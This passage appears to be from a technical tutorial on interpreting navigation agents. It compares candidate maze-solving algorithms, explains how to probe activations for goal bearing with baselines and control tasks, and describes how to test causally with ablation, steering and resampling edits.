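For example, suppose extra walls leave open only columns x = 2 and x = 4, the opening between them, and the side squares (5, 1) and (5, 3). With the opening at y = 4, the first round fills (2, 0), (4, 0) and (5, 3), leaving only the 9-move path. With the opening at y = 0, the procedure needs three rounds to fill squares down the two columns, leaving the 5-move path. The longer path takes fewer rounds because the number of rounds depends on the length of the dead ends. Spreading distances would need 8 rounds for the longer path and 4 for the shorter. A researcher who can stop a network after a chosen number of repetitions could use this difference to tell which of the two procedures it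 uses.

The best evidence that a trained network does something like this comes from *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies DT-Net, an existing network that repeatedly applies the same block of layers to a picture of a maze and outputs a picture of the path. DT-Net was trained only on 9-by-9 mazes that had no loops and whose start square had a single open neighbour. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes of this kind at every size tested, up to 99 by 99.

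When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes, DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly, and running it for more than 30 repetitions made no difference. Its wrong answers still contained the loops, as those of dead-end filling do. The researchers then ran dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. Its output matched DT-Net's in 98.8 per cent of them, including mazes where both were wrong. The shared errors make this match persuasive, since any two correct methods will agree on a maze with one solution.

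DT-Net doesn't fully match dead-end filling. Dead-end filling works when the start square has several open neighbours, like (2, 1) in the corridor example, but DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100 to 72 per cent on 9-by-9 mazes with such starts. Knutson and colleagues therefore say only that it has approximately learned the procedure. They also trained new networks on mazes that included a few loops. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the new networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't match them to any known algorithm. A network that doesn't use a bearing may therefore use a method not listed here.

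*TACIT* (2026) describes a model that turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution over a series of time steps. In all 20 mazes examined, the start, middle and end of the path became visible at the same step. This shows that the model doesn't draw the path outward from the entrance. But several rounds of spreading or filling could still take place within the layers before anything shows in the output, so the result doesn't justify the paper's claim to have decisively rejected step-by-step search.

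### Looking up the answer

An agent that always works in the same place can memorize which move to make for each pair of current square and goal, using only the identities of the two squares. The example grid has 31 open squares, each with 30 possible goals, so a complete table has 930 entries for one position of the opening and 4,650 for all five. This method fails on any pair or layout that training didn't cover.

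The blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, described earlier, learned something like this when the experimenters trained them in a single house with fixed coordinates. They learned near-perfect shortest paths and succeeded in every training episode, but they failed every episode in a new house. In the paper's main experiments, the same network was given a new coordinate system in every episode, so coordinates from one episode were useless in the next.

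Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much an agent needs to know about its goal. In one of their tasks, a simulated walking robot learned from recorded journeys through a large maze. Its policy received either the goal's exact path distances to 256 landmarks, a learned estimate of those distances, or 256 random numbers that identified the goal's square but carried no geometric information. Success rates were 30.0, 32.2 and 31.9 per cent respectively, which are statistically indistinguishable. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agents extract little more than the goal's identity.

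Giving each square of the maze a random code and adding the code for the agent's current square to the input more than doubled the success rate. This would help a lookup, because the codes make it easy to tell apart neighbouring squares with nearly equal coordinates. But it doesn't prove that the policy is a lookup, because a network could learn where each random goal code belongs in a fixed maze and compute a bearing from there. We couldn't tell from success rates whether it did.

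### Following walls

An agent that can feel walls can reach a goal by keeping a wall on one side, say its right, as it walks, without a map or any information about the goal. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, note that this works if a series of connected walls leads to the target, but that disconnected obstacles can send the agent round in an endless loop.

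In the example, the agent meets the wall to its east and turns north to put the wall on its right. If the opening is at y = 4, the agent reaches it in four moves. If the opening is at y = 0, the agent still goes north, and walks around the whole room for 12 moves to reach an opening that was two moves away. In either case, it passes through the squares beside the goal but never reaches the goal itself, because (5, 1) doesn't touch a wall.

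Agents can still learn to follow walls as part of a successful policy. The blind agents spent most of each episode near a wall, although their reward favoured speed. They had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier could predict from their memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision. A classifier using only ten of the 3,072 activations reached 96 per cent. A probe can therefore find a clear linear feature that helps an agent navigate but does not represent the direction to its goal.

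### A bearing that obstacles overrule

Bug algorithms, which McGuire and colleagues survey, combine wall following with a bearing. They are designed for robots that know where the target is but not what lies in between. The robot heads for the target until it hits an obstacle, then follows the obstacle's edge until it meets a condition for leaving. In Bug2, the robot leaves when it again reaches the straight line from start to target, at a point closer to the target than where it first hit the obstacle.

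If the agent keeps the wall on its right and the opening is at y = 4, Bug2 takes it north, through the opening and south to (4, 1), which is on the line. The agent then turns east and reaches the goal after 9 moves, the fewest possible. If the opening is at y = 0, the same rule sends the agent north and around both rooms, which takes 25 moves instead of 5. The bearing changes along the way, from due east at (2, 1) to south-east at (2, 4) and south-west at (6, 4), but the agent ignores it until it reaches (4, 1) and turns east.

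A robot can decide when to leave a wall without using a direction. *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019) describes I-Bug, in which the robot leaves when the wireless signal from the target has peaked and is stronger than it was at first contact with the obstacle.

TangentBug, an algorithm for robots that can sense obstacles at a distance, steers towards an edge of the obstacle ahead. It picks the edge with the smallest sum of two straight-line distances, from the robot to the edge and from the edge to the target. If the example wall had openings at both ends, the sum would be √10 + √13 ≈ 6.8 through (3, 4) and √2 + √5 ≈ 3.7 through (3, 0), so the agent would head south-east, towards the nearer gap. A probe trained on the bearing to the goal might score fairly well on such an agent, because the gap and the goal often lie in roughly the same direction.

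The blind agents behave a little like the bug algorithm, but that algorithm alone doesn't account for their performance. *Emergence of Maps* compared them with a version of the algorithm that always took the better way around each wall. It reached every goal but scored 46 for path efficiency, where 100 means a shortest path every time, while the blind agents scored 62.9.

People also mix methods. In an experiment by Lan and colleagues, participants crossed a grid by choosing either a direction or a picture of an adjacent square at each step. They chose directions for 73.8 per cent of steps in open fields and 63.6 per cent among obstacles, and were more likely to choose by picture near landmarks and goals. Lan and colleagues also trained networks on an equivalent task, and the networks developed units specialized for each method.

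### Moving one thing at a time

The candidates respond to different parts of the scene, so an experimenter can distinguish many of them by changing only one part. The table starts from the grid with the opening at y = 4. When the goal moves to (5, 3), the bearing changes but the route still starts north. When the agent moves to (4, 1), on the far side of the wall, the bearing stays due east but the route now starts east. Each cell gives the internal change, then the first move. The table assumes that an agent guided by a bearing or by two maps tries the axis with the larger offset, that wall followers keep the wall on their right, and that the lookup agent trained only with the opening at y = 4. The row for dead ends refers to the corridor version.

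| Candidate | Only the wall moves (opening to y = 0) | Only the goal moves (to (5, 3)) | Only the agent moves (to (4, 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing alone | None; still east, into the wall | Bearing turns 34° northward; still east, into the wall | Bearing stays the same; still east, now free |
| Comparing maps | None; still east, into the wall | Goal map changes; still east, into the wall | Agent map changes; still east, now free |
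| Best neighbour, with exact distances | Neighbours' distances change; north becomes south | Neighbours' distances all fall by 2; still north | Different neighbours; north becomes east |
| Spreading distances | Distances change on the agent's old side only; north becomes south | Distances change on both sides; still north | No distance changes; north becomes east |
| Filling dead ends | A different path remains; north becomes south | The far end of the path changes; still north | Only two squares remain; north becomes east |
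| Lookup | Same entry; still north, now wrong | Another entry; correct only if learned | Another entry; correct only if learned |
| Following walls | None at first; still north | None; still north | Wall now to the west; north becomes south |
| Bearing overruled by obstacles | Bearing stays the same, overruled; still north | Bearing turns, overruled; still north | Bearing stays the same, now in control; east |

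Moving the wall is the most informative of these changes for telling a bearing from a route, because it leaves the displacement unchanged. If the experimenter tested only the opening at y = 4, several candidates would still look like route finders, because a wall follower and a memorized table both happen to go the right way there.

Ranking exact distances, spreading distances and filling dead ends all produce the same three moves, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network or finding a case where they fail differently. A network that spreads distances should hold a distance map that stays the same as the agent moves, whereas in dead-end filling, the squares left unfilled depend on where the agent starts.

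### Why open rooms can't separate the candidates

Without the wall, nearly all these differences disappear. The bearing is east, the map comparison returns "east", and the square to the east is 2 moves from the goal while the other three are 4 moves away. A good lookup table also gives "east", and a bug goes east because it never meets an obstacle. Only two candidates fail, dead-end filling because there are no dead ends to fill, and wall following because it misses any goal away from the walls.

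In an open grid, the number of moves to the goal is |x_g − x_a| + |y_g − y_a|, so every step that reduces the displacement also shortens the path by one. A probe trained on the goal bearing will therefore do about as well at predicting the route direction, and testing more positions won't distinguish the two.

Obstacles help only to the extent that they force a detour. A simple measure of the detour is the path length divided by the straight-line distance, which is 3 with the opening at y = 4 and about 1.7 with the opening at y = 0. The blind agents' test episodes all had a ratio of at least 1.1, to exclude straight lines. But a path can be 10 per cent longer than the straight line and still start almost directly towards the goal, so an experiment on direction should select its cases by the angle between the bearing and the route's first step.

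## Reading goal direction from activations with probes

In mazes with detours, the bearing to the goal and the first step of the route point in different directions, and a probe can measure which of them a layer contains. Fitting the probe takes only a few lines of code, so most of the work in a probing study is choosing states where a low error would be informative.

### From recorded states to an angular error

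The researcher first runs the agent through many layouts. At each step, they record the activations h of one layer, the positions of the agent and goal, and the action. States close to the goal make poor data for the probe because the bearing changes too fast. A single sideways step changes the bearing by 45° when the goal is one square away, but by only about 6° when it is ten squares away. Beckmann and colleagues left out every state fewer than three moves from the taxi's destination.

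Each remaining state gets a label, the bearing θ = atan2(y_g − y_a, x_g − x_a). Its cosine and sine are the two targets, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimize

Σ [ (w_c · h + b_c − cos θ)² + (w_s · h + b_s − sin θ)² ]

where the sum runs over the training states. The taxi transformer has 1,600 activations per layer, so each readout would have 1,601 adjustable numbers. With 1,600 training states or fewer, such a probe could match almost any labels exactly, including random ones. The researcher therefore needs many more states than that, or a smaller h. Feucht and colleagues describe a recipe for small data sets, which they take from Engels and colleagues: keep only the five directions along which the activations vary most, and fit the readouts to those. This leaves just 12 numbers to fit, but it fails if the bearing accounts for too little of the variation to show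 up in the five.

Beckmann and colleagues built their plane from averages instead. They sorted the states into 16 bins by bearing and averaged the activations in each bin. One axis is the sum of these averages weighted by the cosine of each bin's bearing, and the other is the sum weighted by the sine. Every bin counts equally, so common bearings don't dominate the fit.

The last step is to convert the readouts to angles and score them. The invented data below show what a fitted probe might return for five test states.

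| Agent | Goal | True bearing | Readouts c, s | Recovered angle | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (5, 5) | 53.1° | 0.5, 0.8 | 58.0° | 4.9° |
| (1, 4) | (6, 3) | 348.7° | 0.9, 0.2 | 12.5° | 23.8° |
| (4, 2) | (1, 5) | 135.0° | −0.6, 0.4 | 146.3° | 11.3° |
| (5, 5) | (4, 1) | 256.0° | 0.1, −0.6 | 279.5° | 23.5° |
| (3, 6) | (3, 2) | 270.0° | 0.2, 0.1 | 26.6° | 116.6° |

The error is the shorter angular distance around the circle, min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360° − |θ̂ − θ|), where θ̂ is the recovered angle. Plain subtraction would give the state at (1, 4) an error of 336° instead of 24°. The mean error is 36.0° and the median is 23.5°, and most of the difference comes from the state at (3, 6). Its readout has a length of only 0.22, while the others are all above 0.6, and a readout so close to the centre of the circle barely indicates a direction. A median reported alone, such as the taxi model's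 18.1°, would hide large errors like this one if they occurred in only a minority of states.

The test states should come from layouts and goals that were not in the training data. Neighbouring steps of one journey are nearly identical, so a random split by time step can put near-copies of the training states into the test set. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes from one collection of levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes from another. Beckmann and colleagues tested on unseen rides, but on the same map of Manhattan. That is reasonable for a model that only works there, but it can't show whether the encoding would carry over to another city.

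### What guessing scores

The angular error is the smaller angle between the predicted and true bearings, so it is at most 180°. If a probe outputs uniformly random angles, unrelated to the true bearings, its errors are spread evenly between 0° and 180°, with a mean and median of 90°. This holds however the true bearings are distributed.

A constant guess can have a mean error much lower than 90° if the bearings are unevenly distributed. For example, if the bearings are spread evenly between due north and due east, always answering "north-east" gives a mean error of 22.5°. The researcher should compute the error of the best constant guess on the test states and report it next to the probe's error.

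An average error between 0° and 90° can also arise in different ways. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) reports an error of about 60° for the egocentric goal direction, compared with 90° for a random predictor. A decoder would average 60° if it were exactly right a third of the time and guessed randomly otherwise, or if it always missed by 60°. A histogram of the errors would distinguish these two cases.

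### Other variables that predict the bearing

When the goal never moves, the bearing depends only on where the agent is. Take another invented example, a network with just two activations, which store the agent's own coordinates, h = (x_a, y_a). It contains nothing about the goal, which is always at (3, 3). The probe's four training states put the agent two squares west, east, south and north of the goal. The best fit is

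c = (3 − x_a)/2

s = (3 − y_a)/2

For an agent at (2, 1), a position absent from the training states, the readouts are 0.5 and 1. The recovered angle of 63.4° is exactly right, and the probe is equally accurate on every other square. Moving the goal exposes the problem, which testing on new positions can't do. With the goal at (1, 0), the true bearing from (2, 1) is 225°, but the probe still returns 63.4°.

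Some training tasks have this confound built in. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* compares a "guidance" task, in which the agent must find an unmarked goal that stays in one place, with an "aiming" task, in which a visible cue marks a goal that moves frequently. Only the aiming task would suit a study of goal bearing. Even in that task, the agent's position partly predicts the bearing. For example, an agent against the west wall never has a goal to its west, so guessing "east" is never off by more than 90°. A probe that receives only the agent's position shows how much of the activation probe's score position can explain.

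In open space, the bearing is also hard to separate from the next action. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) describes the same difficulty in animals. Earlier studies had found cells that encode heading towards a goal, but an animal usually moves towards its goal whenever it can. Ormond and O'Keefe recorded from rats on a honeycomb maze, where a rat chooses between two neighbouring platforms, sometimes with neither in the goal's direction. Before choosing, the rat turns and looks in every direction. Many cells each fired most when the rat faced towards a particular point. These points clustered around the goal, and when the researchers moved the goal, the points shifted to cluster around its new location.

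Walls can do the same for an artificial agent. In the earlier grid with the opening at y = 4, an agent at (2, 1) has to move north first to reach any goal on the far side. A goal at (4, 0) lies 26.6° south of east, and a goal at (4, 4) lies 56.3° north of east. The agent's position and next move are the same for both goals, but the bearing differs by 83°. A probe that recovers this difference is using information beyond either of them.

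Walls don't help much if the agent reaches each goal by one habitual route. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* discusses an experiment in which rats ran up a shared corridor towards one of four goal boxes. Place cells fired differently in the corridor depending on which box the rat was heading for, but each box had its own well-practised route, so the cells could have encoded either the destination or the route. Starting the agent from many places helps because it then approaches the same goal along different paths.

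Training can also create a habit. The mouse described earlier trained with its cheese near the top right-hand corner, so its bearings to the cheese and to the corner were often close. For a mouse at (3, 3), the bearings to cheese at (10, 12) and a corner at (12, 12) differ by only about 7°. Placing the cheese all over the maze separates the two bearings, and the researcher can then label every state with both and fit a probe to each.

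A researcher who has only recordings and can't rerun the agent can instead regress out the confounds by predicting every activation from position and action, subtracting the prediction, and fitting the probe to what remains. Engels and colleagues used a similar method to study how Mistral 7B adds days to a weekday. They used regression to predict the model's activations from the starting day and the number of days to add, then subtracted the prediction. In what remained, the answer formed a clear circle, which had not been visible in a plot of the two main directions of variation.

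The regression should treat each square as a separate category, because a network may encode position in ways that a weighted sum of x and y can't capture. When position is the only variable being removed, this means subtracting each square's average activation, as Beckmann and colleagues did for each intersection before fitting their plane. If the goal is fixed, every state on a given square has the same bearing, so no regression can separate bearing from position. And when the action usually follows the bearing, removing the action also removes part of any bearing code. A signal that survives the regression is therefore good evidence of a bearing code, but its disappearance is hard to interpret.

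### Baselines and control tasks

Bearing probes can also be compared with the same two baselines, raw observations and an untrained network. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on the raw observations. Their smallest probes read the activations at a single square and had 160 parameters, while larger ones read a three-by-three patch of squares. Using the larger patch greatly improved the probes trained on raw observations but hardly improved those trained on activations, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

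If an agent sees the whole maze and the mouse and cheese have distinctive colours, their coordinates are roughly weighted sums of pixels, so the raw baseline, a linear probe on the picture, can give an accurate angle. We then can't learn anything about the network from a low angular error at a later layer. The length of the readout is more informative here because it distinguishes bearing from displacement.

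Probes can also score well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the model's first layer, 96.6 per cent on its second, and 96.3 per cent on a version whose recurrent part was untrained.

Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe does when activations and bearings are unrelated. When Beckmann and colleagues shuffled the labels for a probe of the taxi's current intersection, its accuracy fell from 99.3 to 0.03 per cent. But the bearing changes slowly along a journey, and shuffling individual labels destroys that smoothness. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by shuffling whole trajectories of labels between sequences. On one of its tasks, the control probes scored within 0.2 points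 of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the real probes scored close to 100 per cent.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a stricter test because a probe can memorize their random labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. It could evidently have learned nearly any labelling of the words, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

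In navigation, an equivalent control would give each square a random bearing that stays the same whatever the goal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. As a second control, it shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For a navigation agent, the second control would swap the real bearings only among states recorded on the same square. This keeps everything that position can predict but breaks the link with the goal. Swapping only among states that also share an action would control for the next move as well.

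*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't encode the random labels. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, which a language model's activations encode. Similarly, a navigation network should encode the agent's square, so a probe that scores well on random bearings assigned to each square is partly reflecting what the network encodes. The score shows how easily a probe could rely on position, but it doesn't prove that the probe for the real bearing does.

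Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than the one on its second layer, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). A plot of bearing error across an agent's layers should therefore include the control error at each layer.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe usually has a hidden layer, which lets it multiply, divide and compare activations in ways that a linear probe can't. If it does no better than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations recovers the bearing about as well as a more complicated function does. A better score could mean either that the network stores the bearing non-linearly or that the probe computes it from other stored quantities. The second possibility is a particular concern for egocentric bearing, which a hidden layer can compute from an allocentric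 bearing and the agent's heading.

The next table gives invented mean errors for the egocentric bearing in four imaginary networks.

| Network | Linear probe on the layer | Non-linear probe on the layer | Non-linear probe on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15° | 13° | 70° |
| B | 75° | 16° | 70° |
| C | 75° | 16° | 17° |
| D | 88° | 87° | 70° |

Network A has a linear code for the goal's bearing that it must have computed. B and C show the same gap between linear and non-linear probes, but in C the non-linear probe does just as well on the inputs, so the probe itself could be computing the bearing. Network B has made the bearing easier to extract, but doesn't represent it linearly. In D, probes recover less about the bearing from the tested layer than from the inputs.

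*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one may infer features that the network doesn't use. Others argue that only the most complex probe properly estimates how much information the activations contain. That estimate is unsuitable for a study of linear features because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

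When Hewitt and Liang cut a non-linear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy hardly changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This combines the probe's accuracy and complexity in a single measure.

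Mirowski and colleagues used a decoder with a hidden layer, so even an error well below 60° would not have established a linear code. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* recovers the contents of grid squares with a non-linear probe, which cannot establish a linear code either.

### When the probe fails

If a linear probe does no better than its baselines, that rules out a usable linear code for the quantity at that layer in those states, but the activations may still encode it in another form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), plain linear probes did poorly at recovering a model's answers to three-digit arithmetic questions, although other probes recovered them accurately from the same kind of activations. One of the paper's probes computes an angle from two weighted sums, as a bearing probe does.

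The probe may also be using the wrong frame of reference. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a linear decoder could recover position relative to a fixed origin from the recurrent agents' activations, but could not reliably recover position relative to the agent. A study that tested only for position relative to the agent would have missed the spatial code. Alternatively, the bearing to the goal may be present at another layer, since a network has to compute it before storing it and may discard it after choosing an action.

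When a probe fails, a simple check is to fit the same kind of probe, on the same states, to something the layer almost certainly contains, such as the agent's position. If the second probe also fails, the problem is probably in the data or the fitting procedure.

### When the probe succeeds

If the probe beats all its baselines on new layouts and goals, after controlling for position and action, then the goal's bearing can be linearly decoded from the activations. The policy may still not use it, as with the decodable object counts described earlier.

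Belinkov describes a test of whether a property becomes decodable only because it is useful. Ravichander and colleagues trained language networks on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from these networks. For navigation, one could train an agent that sees the goal but is rewarded for something unrelated, such as staying near walls. If a probe predicts the goal's bearing as well from this agent as from the original, its accuracy is not evidence that the original agent needs the bearing.

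Studies that altered activations after probing them have reached different conclusions. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its predictions on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing the properties that probes had decoded most accurately did not always do much damage to the model's predictions.

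## Testing whether the policy uses the direction it encodes

To test whether a policy uses a plane that encodes the goal bearing, a researcher has to edit the activations in that plane while the agent runs and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

### Three edits

Let V be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, and let μ be the average of h over many ordinary states. Then Vᵀ(h − μ) gives the two coordinates of the current state in the plane, and multiplying them by V turns them back into a vector with as many entries as h. Ablation subtracts that vector:

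h_ablated = h − VVᵀ(h − μ)

Steering adds a chosen bearing θ to the result, at a chosen strength r:

h_steered = h_ablated + r · V(cos θ, sin θ)

Suppose a layer has three activations, the plane covers the first two, μ = (0.2, 0.1, 5) and h = (3.2, 4.1, 7). Relative to μ, the state lies at (3, 4) in the plane, with a bearing of 53.1° and a length of 5. Ablation gives (0.2, 0.1, 7), and steering west with r = 5 gives (−4.8, 0.1, 7). Neither edit changes the third activation, so both should preserve whatever it encodes.

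Resampling uses values from a real run instead of chosen ones. If h_A comes from one run and h_B from another, replacing h_B with

h_B + VVᵀ(h_A − h_B)

copies only the plane. Copying the whole of h_A is a cruder test. It can show that something in the layer affects the action, but it carries over the layout and the agent's position along with the bearing, so a network that compares maps or spreads distances would respond to it too.

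### What each candidate predicts

In the earlier grid, with a wall at x = 3 and the agent at (2, 1), the unedited agent goes west if the goal is at (0, 1). Setting the plane to "north" should send the agent north whether the plane holds the goal bearing, the route direction or the next action. Steering the agent along an unobstructed path therefore shows only that the plane influences movement.

Setting it to "east" is more informative because every open square due east of the agent lies beyond the wall. If the policy combines the bearing with the layout, the agent should head for the opening, going north if the opening is at y = 4 and south if it is at y = 0. If the plane holds the next action, the agent should walk into the wall. The prediction for a route code is less certain because a route that starts into a wall never occurs naturally. The agent may try to go east, or another part of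 the network may suppress the blocked move, but the edit gives no information about where the opening is.

Resampling can separate bearing from route without creating such an odd state. The goal is moved to (5, 1), and the agent runs once with each opening. The bearing is due east in both runs, but the route starts north in one and south in the other. If the plane holds the bearing, copying it from the run with the southern opening into the other run should change nothing.

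| What the plane holds | Ablated | Set to "east", opening at y = 4 | Set to "east", opening at y = 0 | Plane copied from the run with the southern opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing, combined with the layout | Stops heading for the goal, still avoids walls | North | South | Still north |
| Bearing, followed regardless of walls | Stops heading for the goal | East, into the wall | East, into the wall | Still east, into the wall |
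| Route direction | Stops heading for the goal | Probably east, into the wall | Probably east, into the wall | South |
| Next action | Loses its choice of move | East, into the wall | East, into the wall | South |
| Something later layers ignore | No change | Still west | Still west | Still north |

An agent that walks into the wall could be following a bearing blindly or carrying out an edited action. These explanations are easier to tell apart in agents that turn. If an intervention holds an allocentric bearing at "north", an agent facing east should turn left and one facing west should turn right. Intervening on a feature for the action "turn left" would make both turn left.

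In a single run, an edit that sets a goal location can also look like one that sets a bearing. In a large open room, agents starting at (2, 1) and (8, 1) should follow parallel paths if the edit holds their bearing at "north". If it sets a goal location of (5, 5), their paths should converge there. The edit to the maze network changes a location, so a similar edit should make the paths converge. Distinguishing displacement from bearing requires another comparison. From (2, 1), goals at (5, 5) and (8, 9) have the same bearing, so copying the plane between the two runs should have no effect unless it also encodes distance.

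The duration of the edit also matters, because repeating it at every step can force behaviour that the network would not sustain by itself. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a stricter test on a recurrent network with 192 hidden activations that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed the hidden state once to alter an object's velocity, then let the network predict twelve steps without further observations or corrections. An edit confined to four dimensions produced the intended motion and passed their controls, but edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls.

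A navigation agent keeps receiving observations, so a single edit to its encoded goal direction may fade even if the policy uses that direction. If the goal is in view, the network can recompute the bearing at the next step. If the agent has to remember the goal, the edit should last longer, provided the network stores the bearing itself rather than recomputing it from a remembered goal position.

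### Controls

Large edits in any direction can disrupt a network, so the researcher should compare each one with edits of the same size in random directions. For ablation, matching only the number of dimensions makes the control too weak. In a layer of 1,600 activations, a random plane contains on average 2/1,600 (0.125%) of the squared length of h − μ, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control removes a different plane in which the activations vary as much as they do in the bearing plane.

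In a steering experiment, the control edit should also resemble a real feature. Beckmann and colleagues tested the taxi transformer's position code by choosing pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. They subtracted the feature for the taxi's actual intersection and added the feature for the other one. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the correct move for the other intersection 93 per cent of the time. It did so 8 per cent of the time when the edit used features of random intersections, and never without an edit.

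Each feature in that experiment was a difference in means, calculated as the average activations at one intersection minus the overall average. Edits using directions from a linear probe succeeded in at most 59 per cent of scenes at any layer tested. A probe's weights are chosen to read a quantity accurately, so moving activations along them may not reproduce how the network varies that quantity. Editing position worked best at layer 11, although position was most readable at layer 18. A researcher who uses the probe's weights to edit only the layer with the best probe score may therefore wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

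The edit needs to be tested at several strengths r. The natural reference for r is the average length of Vᵀ(h − μ) in unedited runs. An edit that works only at ten times that length is poor evidence about how the policy normally works. In the intersection experiment, success was 76.5 per cent when Beckmann and colleagues removed and added features at their average size, peaked at 93 per cent at 1.5 times that size, and fell to 83 per cent at three times.

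An agent that has lost only the direction to its goal should still avoid walls, make legal moves and stop when it reaches the goal. Beckmann and colleagues, for instance, checked that the taxi agent's moves were still legal after they ablated its encoding of direction. If an ablated agent also starts bumping into walls, other damage may explain why it doesn't reach the goal.

Finally, the researcher should choose the plane, layer and edit strength on one set of layouts and test them on another, because the edit may otherwise be tuned to particular corridors. The test should include some bearings that were not used to fit the plane.

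### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the predicted behaviour by putting the network in a state that it never reaches on its own. Suppose the network encodes the bearing as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher replaces only the cosine coordinate. Combining the cosine from a state with an eastern goal and the sine from a state with a northern goal gives (1, 1), which is off the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates will eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape of data. It also reports a measured shift away from natural activations in three common methods, including edits along a difference in means.

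Full ablation can also create unusual states, because it places the state at the centre of the circle, where a network that always has a goal may never produce one. Replacing the component of h in the plane with the one from a randomly chosen run also removes the information about the current goal, but keeps that component within its usual range. Its combination with the rest of h can still be unusual.

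Such departures are sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a weight matrix W and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the edit does not change the product. Grant and colleagues worry about edits that activate a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour, and about edits that cause a change the test does not measure. For instance, a navigation study that scores only the first move would not reveal that the edited agent no longer stops at its goal.

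*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how a silent pathway can mislead. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

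If we copy the part of the hidden state that lies along the sum of the first two units from a run with input 5 to a run with input 1, the state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, even though the edit didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The copied direction tracks the input because it includes the first unit, but changing it affects the output only through the second unit.

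Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and have one give something to the other. They found a direction inside one layer by optimizing for its effect on the output, and it seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping the value along this direction between sentences closed 46.7 per cent of the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard, the figure dropped to 13.5 per cent. Swapping the layer's entire activation widened the gap by 8 per cent. After replacing the layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction with a stronger effect.

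The swap worked much better in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. It closed 140.7 per cent of the gap, so the model came to favour the other name on average, and it still closed 127.5 per cent after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks like this one, where an edit cannot bypass the signal the network normally uses.

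Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is faithful. They apply the test to the third unit in the three-unit network. Part of that unit's direction also lies among the combinations that the output ignores, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Editing with this remainder gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

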